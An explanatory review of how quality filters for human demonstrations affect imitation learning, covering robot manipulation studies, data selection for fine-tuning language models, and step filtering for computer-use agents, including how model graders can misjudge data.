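The success rates for subtle defects are less reliable. The combined score ranked almost every bad demonstration above almost every good one, so its training set must have contained a larger share of bad data than the unfiltered set, yet its policy did as well as the unfiltered one. The smoothness score detected subtle defects no better than guessing, but filtering with it still led to 70.0% success. The standard deviation between seeds was as high as 20 points, so chance may explain much of these results.

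In this test, detection predicted fairly well which scores would help most, but not how much they would help. Ranking the scores by AUROC gives almost the same order as ranking them by success. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones) is 0.86 for early releases and 0.90 for the five results on subtle defects. Yet two scores with similar AUROCs on early releases, nearest-neighbor and alignment, gave policies with success rates 11 points apart. Bedi cites this gap in concluding that detection is a poor guide to a filter's value, though the table as a whole suggests otherwise.

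### How a recording's length gives the answer away

Bedi found a much weaker link in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, which used the bowl task with 16 clean demonstrations and 64 early releases. At first, nearly every score seemed excellent at detecting the early releases. The simulator stopped recording a successful demonstration once the bowl was on the plate, after about 325 steps. After an early release, the arm kept moving without the bowl until the time limit of 500 steps. A program could therefore find every failure from recording length alone, and any score that adds up or averages features over the whole recording partly depends on that length.

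To remove this clue, Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps, the length of the shortest success, before calculating the scores.

| Score | AUROC, full recordings | AUROC, cut to 324 steps | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper timing | 0.957 | 0.804 | 13.3% |
| Smoothness plus gripper timing | 1.000 | 0.761 | 91.1% |
| Nearest neighbors | 1.000 | 0.712 | 58.9% |
| Alignment | 1.000 | 0.638 | 90.0% |
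| Length | 1.000 | 0.500 | Not tested |
| Smoothness | 0.979 | 0.447 | 63.3% |
| Isolation forest | 1.000 | 0.440 | 3.3% |
| Low variation in actions | 0.000 | 0.280 | 77.8% |

The isolation forest went from perfect detection to slightly worse than guessing, with a score of 0.440, though Bedi describes that score as above chance. A user who had seen only the first column would have expected it to work on other data. But if the person recording the demonstrations had pressed "stop" as soon as the bowl fell, the failures would have been shorter than the successes, and longer demonstrations would have indicated success instead of failure.

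Cutting the recordings also hides some defects. Six of the 64 releases came after step 324, so the scores could not reflect them.

### The best detector and a failed policy

Gripper timing gives a low score to demonstrations in which the gripper opens early, which is the defect in this dataset. It had the highest AUROC after the cut, but the policy trained on the demonstrations it kept succeeded in only 13.3% of rollouts. The alignment score detected bad demonstrations less well, yet its policy succeeded in 90.0% of rollouts, close to the oracle filter's 93.3%. Bedi's explanation is that gripper timing kept the bad demonstrations in which the gripper opened latest and discarded some clean ones, while alignment removed the most harmful demonstrations.

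This explanation leaves out how few demonstrations the filters removed. Every filter kept 60 of the 80 demonstrations, and only 16 were clean, so at least 44 of the 60 were bad. Even a perfect ranking would have lowered the share of bad demonstrations only from 80% to 73%. It is hard to see how such a small change could raise success from 3.3% to 90.0%.

The gripper opened at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through the lift. If these points were evenly spread, demonstrations with an open gripper would become the majority 55% of the way through in the unfiltered data and 57% of the way through after perfect filtering. A policy that followed the majority would drop the bowl in both cases. The outcome must therefore have depended on something else, such as which bad demonstrations remained or chance variation in training. Knowing how many clean demonstrations each filter kept would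 help settle the question, but Bedi does not report this.

Chance in training probably had a large effect. Smoothness alone gave 63.3% and gripper timing alone gave 13.3%, but their average gave 91.1%, the best result. The nearest-neighbor policy had a standard deviation of 42 points over three seeds, which is consistent with two runs near 90% and one near zero.

Bedi built three of the scores (isolation forest, nearest-neighbor and alignment) from clean reference demonstrations, which a user might not have. A policy trained on 47 clean demonstrations without a filter succeeded in nine of ten rollouts, so a user who has that many clean demonstrations may not need the contaminated ones.

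Bedi gives the rank correlation between AUROC and success as −0.14, but the published table gives 0.07. The difference hardly matters, because seven scores are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.07 from seven pairs is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8. The audit shows that a good detector can produce a bad policy, but not that detection and success are unrelated.

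Bedi's follow-up, with five seeds and three tasks, confirms that these results are unstable. It used the same contamination rate and again kept 60 of 80 demonstrations. Filtering with the strongest single score from the earlier work gave an average success rate of 92.0% on one task. On another, the five policies succeeded in 90%, 3%, 0%, 97% and 100% of rollouts. Their average of 58.0% was below the 64.0% without a filter. On the third task, the success rate was 30.7%, compared with 97.3% with clean data.

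The follow-up was meant to test whether scoring each phase of the movement separately helps. For each phase, Bedi chose the score that had worked best there, ranked the demonstrations, and averaged the four ranks. This was never the best strategy, which Bedi attributes to dilution: good ranks in other phases can hide a defect in one. Suppose ranks run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A demonstration with an early release might rank 0 in the lift and 0.7 in each of the other phases, for an average of 0.53. That puts it above a clean demonstration that ranks 1 in the lift but 0.3 in each of the others, which averages 0.48. Bedi also tried a confidence threshold of 60%, below which a phase would fall back on a common score. The threshold had no effect because every chosen score passed it, even in phases that contained no defect.

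### Why one number can't describe a filter

AUROC summarizes a whole ranking, but a filter cuts the ranking in one place. Suppose a filter keeps the top three of ten demonstrations, five good (G) and five bad (B). One score ranks them B G G G G G B B B B, and another ranks them G G G B B B B B G G. The first score has the higher AUROC, 0.8 against 0.6, but filtering with it keeps a bad demonstration, while filtering with the second keeps only good ones.

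AUROC also counts all good demonstrations equally. Suppose there are 100 good demonstrations and 100 bad ones, and 10 of the good ones start from the far corner of the table. A score that ranks those ten below all the bad ones, but ranks everything else correctly, has an AUROC of 0.9. A score that misplaces ten randomly chosen good demonstrations in the same way has the same AUROC. If we keep the 90 highest-scoring demonstrations, both filters leave only good ones, but only the first leaves the policy with no example from the far corner.

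### What variety is worth

Adding poor demonstrations improved Mandlekar and colleagues' recurrent network on the square-nut task, but adding good ones would probably have helped more. The network reached 73.3% with 100 good and 100 poor demonstrations, and 84.0% with 200 from a single experienced operator.

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, offered a theory of why quality and skill can differ. They define the quality of a dataset by how closely the states that the trained policy visits match the states that the expert visits. Quality then depends on the learner as well as the data, which fits the finding that the same poor demonstrations helped one network and hurt another. Writing ρ_A and ρ_E for how often the policy and the expert visit each state, they prove that:

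D(ρ_A, ρ_E) ≤ (1/H) Σₜ (H − t) · dₜ

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and H is the number of steps. The term dₜ is the average divergence between the policy's and the expert's actions at step t, and the sum runs from t = 0 to H − 1. In a 200-step task, a divergence at the first step has a weight of 200, while the same divergence at t = 150 has a weight of 50. A score that averages quality evenly over a recording gives both steps the same weight.

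The bound also shows why a score computed from recordings can be misleading. The average in dₜ is over the states the *policy* reaches, but the recordings contain only states the demonstrators reached. If the policy reaches a state that nobody recorded, its actions there can be arbitrarily bad, however clean the data is.

Belkhale and colleagues also estimate how likely the recordings are to cover the next state. For N demonstrations that pass through a state and then scatter because of random disturbances in the environment, the chance that the policy's next state lies close to one of theirs is:

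P = 1 − (1 − erf(ε/2σ)^d)^N

Here ε is the distance that counts as close enough, σ is the size of the disturbances, d is the number of dimensions of the state, and erf is the error function, which comes from the normal distribution. With ε = σ and three dimensions, ten demonstrations give a 78% chance of coverage, and a filter that removes half of them lowers it to 53%. With 50 demonstrations, removing half lowers it only from nearly 100% to 98%. Discarding data therefore reduces coverage much more in rare situations than in those that many people recorded.

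Variety can also hurt the policy when it comes from inconsistent actions. Belkhale and colleagues trained policies on scripted demonstrations with two kinds of random disturbance. Moving the robot after the script had chosen its action left the recorded action correct, and this generally improved the policy until the data became too thinly spread. Changing the action itself made the policy worse, especially in small datasets, even when it produced the same range of states.

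Belkhale and colleagues also measured the human data from Mandlekar and colleagues' study. On the square-nut task, the least skilled operators had the lowest variation in their actions in similar states, and the policy trained on their data succeeded only 2% of the time. A filter for consistency could have ranked their data above everyone else's. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the measure missed an important kind of variety, because these operators grasped the nut in different places. Average demonstration length was a better sign of quality. It rose from 150 steps for the single experienced operator to 190, 250 and 350 for the three groups of decreasing skill, while the policies' success fell from 58% to 36%, 12% and 2%. Length reflected skill in these data, but in Bedi's bowl task it reflected when the recording stopped.

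A more recent experiment by Ai and colleagues tested the effect of variety directly. They trained one version of their robot model without the 20% of the data that covered the most diverse tasks, and another without a random 20%. On short tasks that neither model had been trained on, such as wiping headphones with a cloth, the model trained without the diverse data did much worse. Both versions were missing the same amount of data, so quantity can't explain the difference.

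A filter can also remove every demonstration of a strategy, as in the box task of Agia and colleagues. This is one way a quality score can do worse than random selection.

### Data without mistakes or recoveries

A policy can get stuck after a mistake if its demonstrations are too clean. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) describes an entry to the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated household tasks, and reports that the competition's demonstrations contained no recoveries. When the robot closed its gripper on empty air, it got stuck because its training data had almost no examples of opening the gripper again. The team added a rule that opened the gripper whenever it was closed at a stage where it had never been closed in the training data. This roughly doubled success on selected tasks where failed grasps were common.

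A year later, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reported an attempt to supply the missing examples. The team restarted the simulator from states in which the policy had failed and recorded recoveries from there. This raised success at turning on a radio from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. With longer training, the main policy closed most of that gap without the extra data, so recoveries seem to matter most when a policy is undertrained.

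The same pattern appears outside robotics. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) describes agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. Adding recoveries to the training data, while keeping its total size constant, raised the agents' success after an error from 12.1% to 22.1%. Recoveries of at most five steps supplied most of that gain, raising success to 20.7%. Success on a general test of computer tasks rose less, from 18.5% to 21.4%.

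Some roboticists now deliberately collect demonstrations of recovering from errors. *RaC* (2025), for example, treats recovery as a skill to teach with its own demonstrations. But *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) reports that policies trained on corrections made after an error often backed off or tried again needlessly. Policies did this less when people had stepped in before the error happened. Filtering out some redundant recoveries might therefore help, but filtering out all of them leaves the policy with no examples of how to recover.

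### Saving the good parts of bad demonstrations

A person may reach for the bowl, grasp it and lift it perfectly, then miss the plate. Discarding the whole demonstration throws away three good movements because of one bad one. Sojib, Ghattas and Begum (2025), in *Curating Non-Expert Demonstrations for Safer Imitation Learning*, propose scoring each subtask separately. They first look for demonstrations that are inconsistent with the rest, then describe each subtask by a set of features and measure how far it lies from the usual range. Their measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

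d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the subtask's list of features, μ is the average list, and Σ describes how the features normally vary together. If a grasp usually takes 2 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.5, then judged by duration alone, a grasp that takes 4 seconds has a distance of 4. The method removes the subtasks with the greatest distances. Like any filter based on typicality, it can remove an unusual movement that works.

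*How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) finds that failed demonstrations are more useful for training when they resemble successful ones, probably because a near miss shows which small difference matters. On datasets with randomly chosen failures, the paper's proposed method for learning from failures reached an average success rate of 75.8%, compared with 72.8% for ACT, an existing imitation learning method.

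A fumble and its correction pose a harder problem, because they are next to each other in the recording and a policy should learn only the second. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, use people's retries to tell the two apart. Many programs that estimate progress assume that it rises steadily through a successful demonstration, so they give a fumble credit for moving the task forward. Qin and colleagues' method, ReTVL, works as follows:

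1. A person marks the moment at which each correction begins. Nobody has to mark where the mistake started or where the recovery ended.
2. A network learns to estimate progress from recent camera images. Outside the neighborhood of a retry, its target is the fraction of the demonstration completed, t/T.
3. Near a retry, the network learns from comparisons instead. States shortly before and shortly after the marked moment should have higher values than those right around it.
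4. For each short chunk of actions, the program calculates r, the change in value from the start of the chunk to its end.
5. The chunk's weight in behavior cloning is (r − (μ − 2σ)) / 4σ, limited to the range from 0 to 1, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of r over the dataset.

If μ and σ are both 0.02, a chunk with an average gain of 0.02 gets a weight of 0.5. A fumble that lowers the value by 0.03 gets 0, and a correction that raises it by 0.05 gets 0.88. The method therefore removes the worst moments and keeps the corrections that follow them.

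The researchers tested it on four tasks with a real robot arm, running each policy 20 times. They compared it with a method based on steady progress, using their own implementation of RECAP's value network.

| Task | No weights | Progress-based weights | ReTVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Stacking blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Folding a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Opening a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |
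| Average | 41% | 63% | 80% |

On a separate set of recordings in which people had marked the bad actions, the progress-based network gave those actions an average weight of 0.54, while ReTVL gave them 0.11. With the comparisons in step 3, the network gave a higher value to the state before the mistake 74% of the time. This fell to 49% when a hand-written dip in the progress targets replaced the comparisons.

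Qin and colleagues acknowledge that some retries, such as corrections that fail, don't show a drop followed by a rebound. Their experiment also doesn't compare saving the corrections with removing every demonstration that contains a mistake, so it doesn't show that saving them works better. The method needed 30 annotated demonstrations per task to train the value network.

### Early training and final training

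Large robot models are usually *pretrained* on demonstrations of many tasks, then *fine-tuned* on a smaller set for the task at hand. Poor demonstrations can help in pretraining because the model still has much to learn that does not depend on the demonstrator's skill, such as what objects look like and how the arm responds to commands. An operator who hesitates over a cup still provides images of the cup from many angles. In fine-tuning, the model mostly learns which actions to choose, so it copies bad habits in the data.

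Pretraining on imperfect demonstrations can be far better than not pretraining on them, even without a filter. The most careful evidence comes from Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*. They pretrained three robot models on 5,000 human demonstrations of uneven quality, then fine-tuned them on 354 demonstrations of 24 other tasks. Without any filter, this pretraining raised average success from 8.8% to 57.4% for one model, from 2.5% to 5.1% for another, and from 6.2% to 25.8% for the third. In a separate test on a real robot, pretraining on 19,250 simulated demonstrations raised success from 9.6% to 31.7%.

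For two of the models, Yan and colleagues then compared keeping the best-scoring half of the data with keeping a random half. The score measured how steadily the arm approached the object and moved it toward the goal. Choosing whole demonstrations by score beat random choice by 1.1 and 5.8 percentage points, and choosing short chunks by score beat it by 3.1 and 2.6 points. With a score that treated the approach differently, chunk filtering beat random choice by 3.2 points for one model and lost to it by 3.0 for the other. The benefit of filtering by quality was therefore modest and depended on details of the score.

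One of the controls suggests that variety also mattered. For one model, training on a random half of the chunks gave a policy 3.6 points better than training on a random half of the demonstrations. Neither selection considered quality, but the random chunks included pieces of almost every demonstration, while selecting whole demonstrations left out the objects and scenes in the other half.

Filtering chunks also did better on average than filtering whole demonstrations, but not reliably. Over three training seeds, the average advantage, relative to the success rate of ordinary behavior cloning, was −2% for one model (standard deviation 4 points), 7% for another (28 points) and 6% for the third (8 points). Yan and colleagues note that scores based on progress may undervalue preparation and recovery, which move the task forward only later.

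Adding pretraining data can also lower performance. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) found that adding recordings from other real robots reduced success on a set of simulated tasks from 77.3% to 73.8%, and that adding simulated recordings as well reduced it to 72.1%. All three results were still better than training from scratch, which gave about 67%. The added data was mismatched but not necessarily bad, so a quality filter might not have helped. *Rethinking the Practicality of Vision-language-action Model* (2026) got its best results from training on many tasks in the target setting and then fine-tuning on one. It attributes the limited value of large mixed collections to low-quality samples and mismatched actions.

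The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists failed episodes among the growing sources of training data, made usable by quality labels like those of RECAP and π0.7. No pretraining experiment described here used the same poor demonstrations for pretraining in one run and fine-tuning in another, so the explanation for why the two stages differ is plausible but untested.

### How to test a filter

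The failures in these studies suggest a procedure for finding out whether a filter works:

1. **Check the score against length.** Calculate the AUROC of length alone. If it is far from 0.5, cut all recordings to a common length and score them again. A large change means that the score was mostly measuring duration. Find out whether duration reflects skill or only the moment when the recording stopped.
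2. **Count what the filter removes.** List how many demonstrations it discards from each starting position, for each strategy, and among those with a recovery. If the bad demonstrations are known, also report how many remain. In Bedi's bowl task, this count would have revealed at once that no filter could bring contamination below 73%.
3. **Train on a random selection of the same size.** Without this control, nobody can tell whether a change comes from better data or just from less of it. Match the number of state-action pairs as well as the number of training updates, because a failed demonstration of 500 steps contributes about half as much again as a success of 325. Also train on all the data, and on an oracle selection if the true labels are available.
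4. **Choose the final policy by a fixed rule.** Mandlekar and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each training run, as measured by rollouts. When they used the last checkpoint or the one with the lowest prediction error instead, success was 10% to 100% lower in relative terms. If the filtered and unfiltered policies don't follow the same rule, this difference can easily exceed the effect of the filter.
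5. **Repeat the training with several seeds, and draw a new random selection each time.** If success varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two averages of five seeds has a standard error of about 13 points. Reducing that to 5 points takes 32 seeds for each condition. Extra rollouts of the same policies can't replace extra seeds, because the variation comes from training.
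6. **Measure success by rollouts, and include the rare situations.** Start every policy from the same positions, with some in the far corner and some just after a failed grasp, and report these results separately. If only one start in 20 is from the far corner, a policy that always fails there loses just five points on average, which is too little to notice in most of the experiments described here.

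## Does filtering help when language models learn from human demonstrations?

Filtering can help, but the gains depend heavily on the score and the dataset. It improved models that learned from small sets of written answers, but in collections of millions, selecting by many of the scores worked no better than selecting at random. The clearest gains come from agents that operate a computer, where a grader can judge each click, although the best experiment used recordings of a model instead of people. It is harder to judge whether an explanation of inflation is good than whether a robot has put a bowl on a plate, so written demonstrations are harder to score and their filters are harder to test.

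### Fine-tuning as behavior cloning

Developers turn a general language model into an assistant partly by *supervised fine-tuning*. People write answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to predict those answers. This is behavior cloning on text. The state is the prompt x plus the part of the answer written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. With a threshold, the loss is:

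L(θ) = −(1/N′) Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ log π(yᵢₜ | xᵢ, yᵢ₁ … yᵢ,ₜ₋₁; θ)

Here yᵢₜ is token t of answer i, N′ is the number of tokens kept, and wᵢ is the filter's weight of 1 or 0, as before. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used this loss without wᵢ in the first stage of training InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. That stage fine-tuned GPT-3 on human answers to about 13,000 prompts. Later stages used people's rankings of the model's own outputs.

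A robot policy trained from scratch learns only from its demonstrations, but a language model has already learned grammar, facts and some reasoning from its pretraining text. Fine-tuning on a small part of a dataset can therefore give most of the improvement. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models on more than a million examples and on random samples of 10,000. On average, the samples gave 76% of the full improvement for Qwen2-7B and 70% for Llama3-8B. Discarding data does less harm here than it does for a robot with 50 demonstrations.

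Most prompts also have many good answers. Two people who explain inflation will write different texts, so an unusual answer may still be good, and so may a model that fails to predict it word for word. Ouyang and colleagues found that their models became worse at predicting new demonstrations after one pass through the data, yet people preferred the outputs of models trained for longer.

### Screening the people who write

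InstructGPT's developers filtered demonstrators before collecting their demonstrations. They gave candidates a screening test with four parts:

- how often a candidate agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, for example toxic, violent or political;
- how often the candidate ranked model outputs as the researchers did;
- how well the candidate answered sensitive prompts, on a scale of 1 to 7;
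- which topics and cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge.

The cut-offs were soft, at 75% for the two kinds of agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The researchers used their judgment to make the final choice and hired about 40 people. Screening people this way takes one test per person instead of one score per answer, but it can't catch a careful writer's occasional mistake.

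Ouyang and colleagues don't compare models trained on answers from screened and unscreened people, so it is unknown whether screening helped the model. They did hire a second, unscreened group to evaluate outputs, and its members agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. Screening therefore didn't produce a more consistent group, although its main purpose was to find people who notice harmful content, which agreement rates don't measure.

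The test also favored candidates who shared the researchers' judgment. Where people reasonably disagree about what is offensive, a cut-off on agreement removes differing opinions as well as errors. The standard for a good answer also changed during the project. Labelers put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A helpful answer that gave risky advice could have scored high under the first standard and low under the second.

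### A model as the grader

In 2023, researchers began using language models to grade the answers. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5 and kept those that scored at least 4.5. They first applied this filter to Alpaca, a set of 52,002 examples whose answers came from an older OpenAI model, and kept 9,229 of them, or 18%. Three people then compared answers from a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered set with answers from one trained on the full set. By majority vote, the filtered-set model won on 63 of 160 prompts, tied on 64 and lost on 33.

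The results depended heavily on the threshold because many examples had the same score. ChatGPT graded in half points, and a threshold of 4.0 kept about 39,000 examples, so more than half of the dataset must have scored exactly 4.0. A model trained on those 39,000 examples did better than the full-data model on only two of four sets of test prompts, while the stricter filter improved results on all four.

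The more relevant test for human demonstrations used Dolly, a set of 15,000 prompt-answer pairs written by more than 5,000 contributors at the software company Databricks. The same threshold kept 2,996 pairs, or 20%. The table shows scores for 13-billion-parameter models.

| Test | Random 3,000 | Filtered 3,000 | All 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 36.2 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Reading and arithmetic (DROP) | 31.6 | 34.2 | 26.9 |
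| Programming (HumanEval) | 11.0 | 14.9 | 14.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.4 | 46.9 | 46.1 |
| Average | 30.8 | 33.1 | 30.9 |

Filtering raised the average by 2.2 points over the full dataset, but most of that gain came from the reading test, where even a random fifth of the data beat the full set. Part of the gain on that test had nothing to do with data quality and may have come from shorter training. Every model made the same number of passes through its data, so the full-data model took five times as many steps. Comparing filtered data with randomly chosen data better isolates the grader's contribution, which was 2.3 points for this model and 0.7 for a smaller one with 7 billion parameters.

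The filter could remove a correct answer for being short. One contributor defined a bicameral legislature as a legislative body "comprised of two separate chambers". ChatGPT, the grader, called the answer accurate, concise and clear, but gave it 4.0 because it lacked further information or examples, so the filter removed it. ChatGPT did not mark down short answers consistently, since it gave "George Washington" a 5.0 as the answer to who was the first US president.

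Filtering also changed the mix of subjects. It removed 88% of the Alpaca examples that mentioned common programming languages, compared with 82% of all examples, and the resulting 7-billion-parameter model showed no advantage in coding. Chen and colleagues conclude that the data should stay balanced across categories, which a single threshold doesn't ensure.

### Selecting from millions of examples

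Developers often train assistants on hundreds of thousands of examples or more, and grading all of them with a large model is expensive, so Xia and colleagues tested only scores that need no outside grader. They used six methods to choose 10,000 examples from each of two collections and compared the results with five random selections. None of the methods was significantly better than random choice, though the statistical test compared only a handful of benchmark scores and could have missed a small benefit. Several methods did clearly worse. On one collection, a method that favored hard-to-predict examples gave Qwen2-7B an average benchmark score of 54.0, while the five random selections ranged from 57.0 to 59.3.

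One of the six scores, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), shows how a reasonable idea can fail. It divides the model's average loss on an answer when it sees the question by its loss when it doesn't:

IFD = loss(answer | question) / loss(answer)

If the question lowers the loss from 2.0 to 0.5, the score is 0.25, and the model has little left to learn about connecting the question to the answer. If the loss falls only to 1.8, the score is 0.9, and the filter keeps the example as a useful challenge. However, an irrelevant answer also scores close to 1, because the question doesn't help predict it. Length distorts the score too. Xia and colleagues found that the instructions IFD selected were very short, averaging 42 tokens in one collection.

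*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for selecting training examples from a pool of 5.8 million. In the main test, each method chose 326,000 examples to train one model for seven kinds of task. The table gives the average score over all seven and the scores for two of them. Higher scores are better.

| Selection | Open-ended chat | Short answers about a text | Average of seven |
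|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | 57.4 | 17.0 | 35.7 |
| Hardest to predict | 5.6 | 80.3 | 36.6 |
| Random | 33.9 | 81.5 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 43.2 | 87.9 | 47.5 |
| Curated by people | 54.4 | 86.9 | 49.5 |
| RDS+ | 45.6 | 89.0 | 50.9 |

IFD did better on chat than everything else in the table but nearly destroyed the model's ability to give short answers about a text, so a developer who tested only chat would have chosen it and missed the damage. Balancing the random sample across sources added three points without any judgment of quality, which suggests that variety helps. Xia and colleagues found further evidence of this when they grouped similar examples and took the highest-scoring ones from each group. This raised the averages by three to five points for the score that favored hard-to-predict examples, but none of the four quality scores they treated this way beat the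 average random selection.

A biased score can work less well on a larger pool. Choosing 10,000 examples from 200,000 takes the top 5%, while choosing them from 5.8 million takes the top 0.2%, where the score's biases have more influence. When Ivison and colleagues used IFD to choose 10,000 examples for each task, its average fell from 38.7 with the smaller pool to 35.8 with the larger one.

Preferring long answers can help, depending on the model. Xia and colleagues grouped similar examples and selected by length within each group. Llama3-8B did better with these examples than with any other selection they tried, but Qwen2-7B gained essentially nothing over random choice. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026) warns that a score based on the share of answer text in an example can undervalue short answers that are correct and useful.

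RDS+, the exception in the table, measures relevance more than quality. The user supplies tens to hundreds of examples of the desired tasks, and the method finds training examples that the model represents similarly. It selects matches for each of the user's examples in turn so that no single one dominates. Like the robot filter that compared demonstrations with a few trusted ones, it depends on the examples it is given. In a second pool, RDS+ averaged 76.1 with examples of all the tested tasks, compared with 74.7 for balanced random choice. With difficult chat prompts as the examples, its average fell to 67.3.

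More recent results favor selection more, but the ranking of methods varies between tests. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) selected 70,000 examples from two million and beat training on the full dataset by 0.7 points. In the same test, RDS+ scored slightly below the full dataset. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports its largest gains on noisier collections, up to 4.9 points over using all the data. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), training on a selected 10% beat the full dataset on nearly every test, but IFD did better than a rival method on chat and worse on reasoning.

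Models wrote much of the data in the two large-scale studies, so the results apply only indirectly to human demonstrations. Neither study tested a grader like the one in *AlpaGasus*, so it is unclear whether a stronger judge would beat random selection at that scale.

### Recordings of people using computers

Agents that operate a computer learn from demonstrations similar to those used to train robots. The state is a screenshot with the task and the previous steps, and the action is a click, a keystroke or typed text. According to *PRO-CUA* (2026), filtered behavior cloning is the prevailing way to train these agents.

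Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, collected 22,625 human recordings, averaging 18.6 steps each. Reviewers rated every task as rejected, ok, good or excellent for clarity, variety and complexity. Unlike earlier projects, *OpenCUA* did not require every step to be correct, so that the model could also learn to recover from mistakes.

They then used a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to compare the screenshots before and after each action and flag actions that were wrong or redundant. The agent isn't trained on flagged steps, but later steps can still refer to them. For example, if a person opens the "Design" menu by mistake and then clicks "Insert", the agent trains on the second click and a written explanation that notes the error, but not on the first click.

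Adding such explanations raised success from 11.5% to 15.3% on OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks. That gain reflects the whole method of generating the reasoning, not the step filter alone. A model trained directly on the screenshots and actions, without reasoning, completed only 4.4% of the tasks.

*ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (2026) found that an existing agent, UI-TARS 7B, got worse after further training on the same public collection of recordings. Its success rate on OSWorld fell from 26.3% to between 8% and 10%. Human mistakes in the recordings may have caused the drop, but a mismatch between the recordings and the agent's earlier training could also explain it.

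*WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on filtering steps, though its demonstrations come from an OpenAI agent using live websites, not from people. GPT-4o first removed recordings that failed. Then o4-mini scored each remaining step from 0 to 10 after comparing it with three alternatives. The training loss includes only steps that scored above 5. The rejected steps stay in the input, so the model being trained still sees the situations that follow a mistake.

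Fewer than half of the steps in the successful recordings passed the filter. Training on all 97,000 steps gave an average success rate of 29.9% on ten websites, while training on the 46,000 that passed gave 39.6%. Filtering whole recordings by outcome had left many bad steps in place, and the benefit of removing them outweighed the loss of data.

He and colleagues also tried several thresholds, each time training on 100,000 steps:

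| Threshold | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 29.7% | 40.2% | 43.3% | 41.3% | 42.5% |

Raising the threshold above 4 made little difference. But every dataset had 100,000 steps, and a threshold of 8 requires many more recordings to reach that size, so the comparison leaves out the main drawback of a strict filter. This drawback would be greater for human demonstrations, since somebody has to perform each one. *CUA-Suite* (2026), which adds about 55 hours of expert recordings from 87 professional programs, describes the shortage of good human demonstrations in specialized fields as a bottleneck.

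Realistic tasks produce examples of error recovery as a by-product. For *Qwen-CUA* (2026), annotators carried out complete workflows on personalized desktops, and the recordings include such recoveries and checks of the final result. A model then wrote the reasoning for each step.

### When the grader is wrong

A model that grades human data determines which human behavior another model will copy, so its accuracy matters as much as the demonstrators'. To check o4-mini, He and colleagues graded 100 steps by hand, and their grades matched o4-mini's on 73. o4-mini rejected 16 of the 52 steps that the human graders accepted and accepted 11 of the 48 that they rejected. If the human grades are correct, the filter keeps 69% of the good steps and 23% of the bad ones, which makes it useful because it lowers the share of bad steps in the data from 48% to 23%.

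He and colleagues report that most disagreements arose because o4-mini penalized exploration that wasn't wrong. An agent trained on its choices therefore sees fewer examples of someone exploring an unfamiliar page. A model judge in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) had a similar level of agreement, matching the majority of human reviewers 76.6% of the time.

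Asking the same grader again doesn't reveal such errors, because it can repeat the same mistake every time. When o4-mini scored 230 steps five times each, its scores varied by only 0.81 points on average. Training a cheaper model to imitate the grader passes on its mistakes. A small model that He and colleagues trained on o4-mini's grades, rather than human ones, raised success on one benchmark from 27.0% to 35.4% when used for filtering, compared with 38.4% for o4-mini itself.

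Errors of fact are harder to spot than wrong clicks. One answer in Dolly recommends a day in New Delhi and says that the Qutb Minar is considered the tallest minaret in the world. It is about 73 meters tall, while the minaret of the Hassan II Mosque in Casablanca is about 200. ChatGPT rated the answer accurate and gave it a score of 4.5, enough to pass the filter. It suggested only adding details such as opening hours.

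Filtering can make the data worse if the grader has learned a false belief, even without sabotage or poisoned text. Suppose 100 people answer questions on a subject that the grader gets wrong, and 70 of them are right. The grader gives high scores to the 30 wrong answers, which match its false belief, and low scores to most of the correct ones. If only 10 correct answers pass, the share of wrong answers rises from 30% to 75%, and the trained model learns the error from data that its developers consider clean. Raising the threshold makes this worse, because the wrong answers have the highest scores.

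Neither the scores nor an evaluation by a model that makes the same mistake can reveal the problem. This risk is common, because developers often use related models for filtering and testing. *WebSTAR* used GPT-4o to decide both which recordings had succeeded and whether the trained agent had succeeded. *AlpaGasus* used ChatGPT to filter the data and GPT-4, from the same company, to judge most of the results. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this with their human comparison and by repeating the Alpaca experiment with Claude 2, a grader from another company. In that repeat, filtering improved results on three of the four sets of test prompts.

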